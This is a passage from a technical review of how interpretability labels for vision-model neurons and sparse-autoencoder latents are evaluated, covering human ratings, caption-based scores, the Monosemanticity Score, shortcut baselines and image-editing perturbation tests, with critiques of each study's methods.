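| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.087 |

These results replace those in the 2025 preprint, which used 90 images per neuron and two raters, at a cost of $720. The preprint's averages were higher: 0.195 for Linear Explanations, 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect, and between 0.120 and 0.125 for the other three. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect came first and second in both versions, but the order of the other three changed, so their ranking is unreliable.

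Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is also less certain than the averages suggest. Using only the raters' answers, the difference was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16). Adding the SigLIP prior made it significant, but Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so the labels and the scoring may share SigLIP's mistakes.

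The shared model probably does not explain the whole increase. On ViT-B/16, the SigLIP prior also more than doubled the score of MAIA, which does not use SigLIP, so some of the increase must come from removing the raters' mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues got the same ranking when they repeated the analysis with SigLIP 2, but that model is from the same family, so it is not an independent check. Linear Explanations also chooses its labels by their correlation with the unit's responses, which is what the study measures.

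The workers often disagreed about what the images showed. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Some labels, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", gave the workers little to judge. The quality of the raters also mattered, since three of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.77 on the ten test neurons, compared with 0.40 for the workers.

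### What a correlation below 0.2 means

Suppose a unit responds strongly to 500 of the 50,000 images, and its label fits 500 images. If the correlation is 0.2, the two groups share about 104 images. Chance alone would give an overlap of about five, so the label is clearly related to the unit's responses. But someone who used the label to predict strong responses would be wrong about nearly four in five of the images they picked, and would miss the same share of the strong responses.

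The true correlations may be higher, because the raters' errors lower the scores. In the SigLIP simulation, the one-concept labels from Linear Explanations scored 0.30 on ViT-B/16, though that figure could be too high because SigLIP was also used to choose the labels. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a unit's responses.

The averages also hide large differences between neurons. Several neurons in ViT-B/16 had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibexes and mountain goats. Oikarinen and colleagues saw no very high scores in ResNet-50, where one neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates. A method's average is therefore a poor guide to any particular label, and a reader who wants to rely on a label needs the score for that neuron.

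### Why the language-model methods did not win

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect are not limited to a list of words, but they take far longer. Labelling the whole ResNet-50 layer took about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect and an hour with Linear Explanations, compared with 55 hours for Describe-and-Dissect and an estimated 255 for MAIA.

Oikarinen and colleagues think both methods scored low mainly because they concentrate on strongly activating images and so produce labels that are too specific. This fits what Oikarinen and Weng found earlier, that images causing weaker activations are often very different from the top ones. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect also uses only the top 100 images and came second. A single common word may be less likely to be too narrow than a detailed phrase.

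The other reason they give is that the quality of the descriptions varies. MAIA produced the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but missed the concept entirely for other neurons. On the first attempt, it returned no description for about 10 of the 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 20 of the 100 in ViT-B/16.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B instead of the original GPT-3.5 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect, and GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4V in MAIA. The substitutions probably did not cause the low scores, since GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4V, and Bai and colleagues had already found that Llama 2, an older model than Llama 3.1, did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. But both replacements date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do in the same role.

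Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against applying the ranking to other kinds of unit, because they tested only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection might have done better on early layers or on networks trained to recognise scenes, because Broden's concepts suit those better. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language-model methods to do better on SAE latents, which the strongest activations may describe more fully. Workers without specialist knowledge may also favour simple labels, and would probably give a poor score to a correct label such as "lung opacity" if they couldn't recognise it on an X-ray.

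### How confident people are in the names they choose

Oikarinen and colleagues had people check labels that software had chosen. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) instead had people write the descriptions themselves and say how confident they were. They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) are "foundation models", general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. The two DINO models learned from images alone.

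The units were SAE latents. Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on each model and chose 559 ImageNet images from different broad categories. For each image, they selected the three latents that contributed most to a classifier's answer. Participants saw a latent's nine top-activating images with heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it strongly. They then did one of two tasks:

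- In the naming task, they wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task covered about 300 latents per model, with about three descriptions each.
- In the pointing task, they saw a new image and clicked where they expected the latent to be active.

After excluding people who failed the attention checks and other criteria, Colin and colleagues had about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

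A description's plausibility was its average CLIP similarity to crops from the nine top images. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from other latents averaged 0.19. Agreement was the average similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

The pointing score depends on the heatmap for the new image. If p is the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and m is the share with a value below the average, then

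score = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m) when p is at least m, and 0.5·p/m otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5 whether the latent is active in one small spot or across the whole image. If 60% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 90% of all pixels, the click scores 0.875.

The table gives the median for each model, except for confidence, which is an average. Pointing scores are multiplied by 100:

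| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last for pointing and agreement and second to last for plausibility. However, the differences in confidence are small, and DINOv2 rose to third out of six for plausibility when BLIP replaced CLIP as the scoring model. Its low agreement is firmer evidence of misplaced confidence, because people who give different names to the same latent cannot all have chosen the best one.

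Colin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.34 between confidence and plausibility, and of 0.30 between confidence and agreement, so confidence is a weak guide to a good description. They show examples of confident but implausible names but don't report what share of all names are like this. As a rough guide, if confidence and plausibility were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.34 would mean that about 38% of the more confident half of the names were in the less plausible half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A name in the less plausible half may still be correct, so this is not an error rate.

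Plausibility is also an easy test for a name to pass, because it checks the name against the same top images the name was based on. The pointing task uses a new image, but participants answer from the pictures and don't need a name.

Colin and colleagues think free descriptions cannot yet be tested directly against the vision models, because the models can't be used to check reliably whether a description matches one of their internal features. CoSy's generated images could partly test the descriptions, but they would not detect descriptions that are too narrow.

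The four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Latents active in a small area of the image were easier to point to and name. Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's ability is unrelated to how interpretable it is. By their test, a rank correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.81 to be significant. The correlation between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, which could easily reflect a real trade-off.

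### Guessing by elimination, and replacing the raters

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, and asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Participants can choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if corn appears in the least-activating images and in one of the new images, they can pick the other one.

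Colin and colleagues replaced the most-activating images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Raters' accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. With the most-activating images, accuracy had been 83% and 80%, which made the ResNet-50 look easier to interpret. But the transformer gained more over its new baseline, about 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

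Software can also replace the participants. Zimmermann and colleagues later automated their task with a measure of visual similarity, and its results correlated with people's answers. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes an odd-one-out task, which involves finding the image that does not belong with the others. Instead of people, it uses models such as DreamSim and LPIPS, which imitate human judgements of visual similarity. If a unit's top-activating images have a common theme, an image from outside the set should be easy to spot. A second version compares the top images of different units to estimate how many distinct concepts a group of units covers.

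Because AutoPsych needs no labels, it can identify a unit with a clear visual theme that nobody has a word for, but it cannot test whether a label is right. It also relies on the most strongly activating inputs, so it can miss a polysemantic unit's weaker responses. Issa and colleagues' conference abstract describes the tasks but reports no results, so how well they match human judgements of units remains to be shown.

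### When the label depends on the images searched

Even error-free ratings of every image in a dataset can support the wrong label. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and the only striped things in a dataset of 10,000 wildlife photographs are 100 zebras. The label "zebra" then has a correlation of 1 with the unit's responses. If the 10,000 images instead include 100 zebras and 300 striped shirts, awnings and road crossings, the correlation falls to 0.49, even though the unit is the same and the ratings are still perfect.

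Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem for a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), mentioned earlier. Individual neurons seemed to change their meaning from one dataset to another, and so did directions that combined several neurons. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset, and they recommended testing a proposed meaning on several datasets.

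Vision models can produce the same illusion, as INVERT's "African chameleon" unit showed when Bykov and colleagues added images with Chinese watermarks. Oikarinen and colleagues' correlations are also specific to ImageNet, because both the labels and the ratings came from its validation images. For some evidence about other datasets, they repeated Bai and colleagues' test of whether labels can help someone find a ResNet-50 neuron that picks out a new class. The average AUCs, with images of the class as positives, were:

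| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

All of these are well above chance, so the labels carry over to other datasets to some extent. Linear Explanations also ranks first when the scoring uses neither SigLIP nor human raters, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect on Places is negligible. The experiment does not measure how much accuracy the labels lose outside ImageNet, which would require running the same test on ImageNet. It also covers only the neuron that best matches each class, so it cannot show how many of the other labels would change if the search started from different photographs.

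## Scoring sparse-autoencoder features through captions of image patches

At the price Oikarinen and colleagues paid for human ratings, rating one label for each latent in an SAE with 12,288 latents would cost about $26,500. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of that size on vision models and scored their latents automatically, adapting the Autointerpretability Score from research on language models. Without seeing the images, a language model reads captions of small squares cut from them, writes a label for each latent, and uses the label to predict how strongly other squares activate that latent.

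### From tokens to squares

The score began as the simulation test that Bills and colleagues designed for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the labels and then predicted activations from them. A more direct test would replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that this was expensive, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and real activations.

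*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the score to SAE latents. A latent that GPT-4 labelled as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, and one labelled as responding to actions scored −0.11. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that generates the label from five strongly activating texts and tests it on the mixture of top and random texts described earlier.

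Images have no tokens, so Chiaburu and colleagues made a substitute:

1. They train an SAE on the vision model's activations for each patch of an image. Most earlier vision SAEs used one list of activations for the whole image.
2. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA 1.5, an image-to-text model from 2023, describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square. The latent's value for a square is its average activation there, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10.
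3. They find the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, a family of open language models from Google, reads the 80 captions and values from five of these images and writes a label.
4. Gemma then reads the label and 160 new captions, from the other five top images and five random ones, and predicts a value for every square.
5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the 160 predicted and real values.

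In one example from a collection of bird photographs, Gemma labeled a latent as responding to green vegetation. Among the squares it had read, one with a leaf had a value of 6 and one with feathers had a value of 3. A square of cloudy sky also had a value of 6, but the label doesn't mention sky. In the test, Gemma predicted 9 for a square of grass with a real value of 5, and 0 for a square of water with a real value of 2. The score was still 0.76, because correlation measures only whether the predicted and real values rise and fall together.

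### Scores for 27 combinations

Chiaburu and colleagues combined three kinds of SAE with three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer) and three image collections (birds, 100 ImageNet classes and the everyday objects of Caltech 101). The "vanilla" SAE is the kind described earlier. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. A matching-pursuit SAE selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution, and then selects the one that best fits what remains.

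The table gives the range over nine combinations for each kind of SAE. R² is the share of the variation in the vision model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Share of latents active | R² | Mean caption-based score | Average of the nine means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

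TopK SAEs scored lowest for every vision model and image collection, though they reconstructed the activations almost as well as the others. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a language model can describe the latents.

These results are a poor guide to vision SAEs in general, because two of the three kinds were hardly sparse. The vanilla SAEs used about 6,100 active latents to reproduce a list of only 384 or 768 numbers, and the TopK SAEs used about 2,400. The third kind, matching pursuit, used 100 and had the highest average score. By comparison, the SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* mostly used about 20.

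Chiaburu and colleagues also scored only 200 latents from each SAE, less than 2% of the total. They chose the ones with the highest average activation over all images, which favours latents for common things such as sky and foliage. A latent for one bird's unusual crest would probably not be chosen.

### The shuffled captions and the survey

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each square's value was paired with the wrong caption. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. They ran this control only on the vanilla SAE trained on DINOv2's activations for the bird photographs.

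The drop confirms that the score depends on captions that match the squares. Testing whether it also depends on the label would require keeping the captions in place and giving Gemma the label of a different latent.

The survey compared Gemma with people on two latents from a matching-pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague, leaving 16. Participants saw the images themselves, with a value of 0, 1 or 2 on each square. They described what activated each latent and then predicted the values for ten new images per latent. The main comparison used 14 of these 20 images, because the real values were all zero on the other six.

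For each of the 14 images, Chiaburu and colleagues calculated how well Gemma's and people's predictions each matched the real values. The correlation between these two sets of scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anything from very weak to very strong.

Even a precise estimate would show only that Gemma and people find the same images easy. Comparing SAEs depends on whether they find the same latents easy to describe. Both scored higher on water than on branches (0.88 versus 0.66 for Gemma, 0.63 versus 0.51 for people), but with only two latents, their rankings would match half the time by chance.

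Both latents also respond to large, familiar parts of the scenery. The survey is modest evidence that captions work for such latents, but almost no evidence that they work for a latent that responds to a small detail, such as a faint ring around a bird's eye.

### An unclear latent, a poor caption or a weak language model

A low score may mean that the latent has no clear theme, or that it has a clear theme that the captions left out. Suppose a latent responds to hooked bills, but LLaVA describes every bird's head as "brown and white feathers with an open beak". Gemma then reads the same words beside both high and low values, so the latent looks random.

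The grid loses detail too. If the vision model divides an image into 16 × 16 patches, each square of the grid averages 16 of them. A latent that responds strongly to only one of those patches is then given a sixteenth of that response for the whole square. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in Gemma's labels were rather generic, as we would expect if the captions or the grid had removed specific details.

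The third possibility is that the language model is too weak to find the theme or to use the label. To test this, Chiaburu and colleagues ran several sizes of Gemma on 100 latents from the same combination as the caption control:

| Model | Parameters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2 billion | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 billion | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.33 |
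| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 0.33 |

The smallest models scored lower, but scores stopped improving well before the largest model, so a weak language model is unlikely to be the main reason for the scores of about 0.35. But all six models read LLaVA's captions, so the experiment does not show whether the captions or the latents limited the scores. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute a low score to the latents alone.

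Using a second captioning model would help to settle this, and so would scoring units with known concepts, such as units trained to detect the colour of a bird's wing. A low score for those units would have to come from the captions, the grid or the language model. Without such checks, score differences between SAEs are hard to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, in language models, choices such as the labelling model and the example texts changed scores more than the design of the SAE did.

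Newer models can also judge the images directly, without captions. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a latent, either as text or as example images, and has it predict which of two images activates the latent more. The test covers 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and vision model. Comparing the two kinds of explanation can help measure how much is lost when a latent is put into words.

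### The Monosemanticity Score

Another way to avoid poor captions is to use no words at all. The Monosemanticity Score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other:

score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The value aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The similarity sᵢⱼ comes from a separate image model, usually DINOv2. The score is therefore an average similarity that gives the most weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit.

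Suppose two koala images have activations of 1 and 0.8, a lorry image has 0.2 and a chair image has 0. The similarity is 0.9 between the koalas and 0.1 for every other pair. Pairs that include the chair have zero weight because its activation is zero. The other three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.016) / 1.16, or 0.65.

A set of 50,000 images has 1.25 billion pairs. In *MonoLoss*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed how to compute exactly the same score in one pass through the images, cutting the time from 19 minutes to less than a second.

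To check the score against human judgement, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* asked people which of two units had the more focused set of images. The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 83% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement rose from 57% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. But people saw only the 16 top-activating images for each unit, so the study does not test how well the score reflects weaker activations.

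A latent's weaker activations can come from very different images than its strongest ones. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent that responds most strongly to images of polar bears and ice, but whose weaker activations include images of sports and food. When they made the score part of the SAE's training, the same latent responded mostly to bears at all activation strengths.

The score cannot reveal a wrong label because it doesn't use labels. It also depends on the image model's measure of similarity. A latent that responds reliably to the colour red could score low if its images show tomatoes, buses and curtains.

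### Two versions of one formula

Chiaburu and colleagues report extremely low Monosemanticity Scores, between 0.0004 and 0.106. They compare these with scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original study and point out that their SAEs were trained on patches instead of whole images. Much of the gap is probably due to their formula, which divides by n(n − 1), where n is the number of images, instead of by the sum of the weights.

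That version matches an early draft of the original study, but the published version corrects it. The draft's results include scores of 1.00. The formula with n(n − 1) could produce that score only if every image activated the unit fully, so the mistake was probably only in the text.

The difference is large for units that activate rarely. In the koala example, the formula with n(n − 1) gives 0.126 instead of 0.65. Adding 996 more images that do not activate the unit leaves the published score at 0.65 but reduces the n(n − 1) score to about 0.0000015. With the published formula, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found average scores between 0.12 and 0.59 for SAEs trained in the ordinary way.

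This also affects comparisons between SAEs. Matching pursuit has by far the fewest active latents. Its caption-based scores were high, but it had the lowest Monosemanticity Scores, between 0.0004 and 0.015. The published formula might well reverse that ranking.

### Measures that do not agree

The linear representation hypothesis, which gives the paper its title, is the idea that a network represents each concept people would recognise as a direction in its activations. SAE researchers usually assume that many such directions exist, that they are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. They often judge an SAE by whether it has these properties. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that an SAE could have all these properties and still have latents that mean nothing to people.

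They compared the caption-based score and the Monosemanticity Score with five other measures over the 27 combinations:

- R², the quality of the reconstruction
- the share of latents that are active
- coherence, the highest similarity between any two of the SAE's directions
- connectivity, the share of pairs of latents that are ever active in the same image
- the OOD score, how far the directions are from the nearest real activations.

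The share of active latents, coherence and the OOD score were the only measures that correlated strongly with one another, with an absolute correlation above 0.6 for each pair. The caption-based score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. Its correlation with the Monosemanticity Score, calculated from the reported averages, is about −0.33.

Some of this disagreement has little to do with interpretability. Connectivity is 1.0000 for 23 of the 27 combinations, so it can hardly correlate with anything. Coherence depends on the single most similar pair among 75 million, so one pair of near-duplicates can push it close to 1. The share of active latents has only three levels, one for each kind of SAE, so its correlations mostly compare three designs rather than 27 independent cases. The formula with n(n − 1) also distorts the Monosemanticity Score.

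The same problem affects a comparison between SAE latents and ordinary neurons. In DINOv2's last layer, the latents had the higher caption-based score (0.35 against 0.28), while the neurons had the higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against 0.050). The formula with n(n − 1) favours units that are active on most images, as neurons often are. In an early layer, latents and neurons both had caption-based scores of about 0.30, but the neurons' average covered only 19 of the 200 selected. The correlation was undefined for the other 181 because their real and predicted values were all zero.

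### Rules that never read the label

Besides the file-order rule described earlier, Chen found a shortcut in fuzzing, another test of labels for language models. In fuzzing, a language model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Its score is the average of its accuracy on texts that activate the latent and its accuracy on texts that do not.

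Chen compared the language models' stored answers for 500 latents of GPT-2 small with a rule that only counts marked tokens. In texts that activate the latent, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In the other texts, it marks as many random tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating texts get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating texts.

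The rule answers "no" when a text has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating texts. Its accuracy was 0.969 without reading the label, compared with 0.838 for the language models. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Chen supplied the number of marks. A version that used only the marks reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a smaller set of 27 runs with a newer model, Gemma 2, the difference between that version and the language models was too uncertain to show which was more accurate.

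The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance (0.50), but rerunning one of the language models on the new items hardly changed its accuracy.

Chen proposes that researchers report each score next to the best result that any such rule achieves on the same items. A score then counts as evidence about the label only if it meets two conditions:

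score with the real label > best rule

score with a shuffled label ≤ best rule

Chen showed that labels can pass a simulation test. On ordinary passages cut at random positions, predictions by a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels, and 0.013 when it used shuffled labels, which belong to other latents. A rule that always predicted activation at one position scored 0.171, even when Chen used the real activations to choose the best position for each latent.

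Chen also tested whether a clue in the test can change how latents rank. Jev ranked 49 latents on passages where the strongest token was usually in the middle, which is a clue to the answer, and again on passages without that clue. The rank correlation was 0.73, with no clear sign that the clue had changed the order. But the analysis was not very sensitive: when Chen planted such a clue for half of the latents, it detected no harm in any of 200 trials. Published rankings could still be right, but this result is weak evidence that they are.

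### Five top images and five random ones

Chen tested only text, so it is an inference that the results apply to images. The caption-based score uses the same mixture of top and random inputs, and a simulator can score well by recognising the top images without knowing which of their squares activate the latent.

The highest possible score from giving every square in an image the same value is

η = √(variance between the images' averages / total variance)

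Suppose the squares average 5 in the top images and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 within each image. The variance between images is then 4 and the total variance is 8, so η is 0.71. That is well above all 27 mean scores, although it requires no knowledge of individual squares.

The vegetation latent shows how this could happen with real values. Chiaburu and colleagues print the results for 11 of its 160 squares, six from one image and five from another. Gemma's predictions for these squares have a correlation of 0.94 with the real values. Assigning 1 to every square from the first image and 0 to every square from the second gives a slightly higher correlation of 0.97. The full set of 160 squares could show how much of the overall score of 0.76 comes from telling images apart, but 11 are too few.

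Using the label to tell the images apart is legitimate. A label such as "water" should help to pick out photographs of lakes. But when half of the images are random, a vaguer label or another latent's label might work nearly as well. Five random images, like five random texts, are also too few to expose most overly broad labels.

Chiaburu and colleagues could address this for images with two additions. They could run Gemma with shuffled labels, as Chen suggests, and report the correlation within images, after subtracting each image's average from its squares. Their survey already scored each image separately, but only for two latents.

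### Choosing one description out of five

A multiple-choice test requires a single decision instead of the 160 predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for SAEs trained on 909,873 CT and MRI images. The SAEs reproduced activations from DINOv3, a general vision model, and BiomedParse, a medical one.

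For each latent, MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and text, wrote a description from five of the 20 top-activating images and information such as the type of scan and the patient's age. Wesp and colleagues chose the five images that differed most from one another, so a description had to cover some variety. In a separate run, MedGemma saw the same five images and ranked the correct description and four randomly chosen descriptions of other latents by how well they fit the images.

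The judge ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents and 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents, compared with 20 expected by chance, so the descriptions clearly contain information about the images. But the judge saw no new images, so a description that is too narrow can pass, even if it fits no images other than those five. A description that is too broad can also pass, because the judge never sees images that do not activate the latent.

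The random alternatives make the task easier. If a latent responds to the left kidney in CT images, the vague description "CT of the abdomen" will easily beat descriptions of a knee, a skull and two chests. Alternatives from other abdominal latents would show whether the description identifies the kidney. Wesp and colleagues also tested only the 100 latents from each SAE whose top images were most consistent in the organs they contained, so 83% and 70% are not estimates for the thousands of others. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, so it could misidentify an organ in both steps without lowering the result.

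Wesp and colleagues also tried using the descriptions to search for images. A language model chose latents whose descriptions matched the request "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient". The search found abdominal CT images with DINOv3's latents. With BiomedParse's latents, it returned chest images because none of their available descriptions covered only abdominal CT images.

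## Changing one attribute in an image to see whether the labelled unit responds

A latent labelled "striped belly" can score well on photographs without responding to striped bellies. If most of the striped bellies in a collection belong to a few species of sparrow, the latent may be responding to the sparrow's shape or the grass around it. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the belly, the bird and the grass would still appear together. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test for this by editing only the belly and checking whether the latent's response changes.

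### Finding the latents for an attribute

Klotz and colleagues start from an attribute that people have annotated and look for latents that match it, whereas most labelling methods start from a unit and look for words to describe it. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with 80 annotated kinds of object. They trained SAEs with between 128 and 4,096 latents on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

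A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. The simplest match for an attribute is the latent with the highest F1. But an SAE often divides one concept among several latents (feature splitting), so Klotz and colleagues also match an attribute to a small group of latents, which counts as active when any member is.

They build the group one latent at a time. Suppose h images have the attribute and activate the latent, f images activate it without having the attribute, and m images have the attribute without activating it. The recommended version ranks latents by

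F0.5 = 1.25h / (1.25h + f + 0.25m)

whereas F1 is 2h / (2h + f + m). F0.5 therefore penalises a false activation four times as heavily as a miss, because another latent can still cover the images that this one misses.

In an invented example with ten photographs, birds 1 to 6 have striped bellies:

| Latent | Active on | F1 | F0.5, first step | F0.5, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0 |
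| B | 1–8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| C | 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| D | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |

B has the highest F1 of any single latent, but it is also active on two birds without striped bellies. The group search picks A first and crosses off birds 1 to 4. In the second step, only birds 5 and 6 count as having the attribute, so C scores 1. Together, A and C cover exactly the six birds with striped bellies, for an F1 of 1. The search stops when adding another latent would not raise F1, or when the group reaches a maximum size, usually three.

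Crossing off the birds keeps the search from choosing D, which had the second-highest score in the first step but adds nothing to A. Klotz and colleagues compared their search with a simpler method that takes the latents with the highest individual scores. For groups of ten latents in one SAE trained on COCO, the simpler method scored 0.08 and their search scored 0.34, with the score of an untrained SAE subtracted from both.

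The search cannot repair every kind of split. Klotz and colleagues give the example of striped bellies split between one latent for stripes and another for bellies. A group with both would be active on every striped wing and every plain belly, because the search cannot require both latents to be active at once. The search works when each latent covers some of the striped bellies, such as those of sparrows or those of owls.

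### Making the pairs of images

Klotz and colleagues used Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs, to make two sets of paired images. For synCUB, they gave Flux2 a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute, and told it to give the bird that attribute while keeping the bird's identity, pose and background the same. A typical edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one, which removes one annotated attribute and adds another.

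For synCOCO, the generator removed every instance of one kind of object and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects because putting a car in place of a kitchen table, for example, would make the picture unrealistic.

A classifier trained on the original annotations checked both images in each pair and flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs. Four of the researchers then reviewed the flagged synCUB pairs by hand and removed 130, leaving 2,933 of the original 3,063 pairs. For synCOCO, they started with 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534, all of which someone had inspected.

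Some faulty pairs remain in synCUB. When the researchers reviewed a sample again without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs and 20.7% of the flagged ones. The original review had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so it was probably too lenient. In synCOCO, the classifier did little to identify faulty pairs. People rejected 36% of the unflagged pairs they reviewed and 37% of the flagged ones, though the flagged ones included more rare objects.

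### Computing the perturbation score

The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, compares the matched latents before and after an edit. If a group switches on, the change is +1, and if it switches off, the change is −1. The score is the average change for the added attributes minus the average change for the removed ones. Suppose four edits each turn a solid belly into a striped one:

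| Pair | "Striped" latents | "Solid" latents | Change for "striped" | Change for "solid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off → on | on → off | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | off → on | on → on | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | off → off | on → off | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | on → on | off → off | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so the score is 1. The maximum is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, which has no added objects. In the fourth pair, the "striped" latents were already on when the belly was solid, as we would expect if they respond to sparrows.

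Zaigrajew and colleagues had already removed labelled objects from photographs, but they presented individual cases, whereas Klotz and colleagues average over thousands of pairs. Klotz and colleagues also choose their pairs without searching for photographs that strongly activate the latent, so a latent that seldom responds to its concept gets a low score.

Counting latents only as on or off ignores how strongly they activate, so a fall in activation from 9 to 0.1 does not change the score. An edit can also switch off an irrelevant latent, because the TopK SAEs allow only 32 active latents per image and strengthening one can push another out. Klotz and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that a latent that signals different concepts at different strengths has not separated them well enough. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strength, and the latents it chose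 had lower perturbation scores. But the perturbation score itself ignores strength, so the comparison was not neutral.

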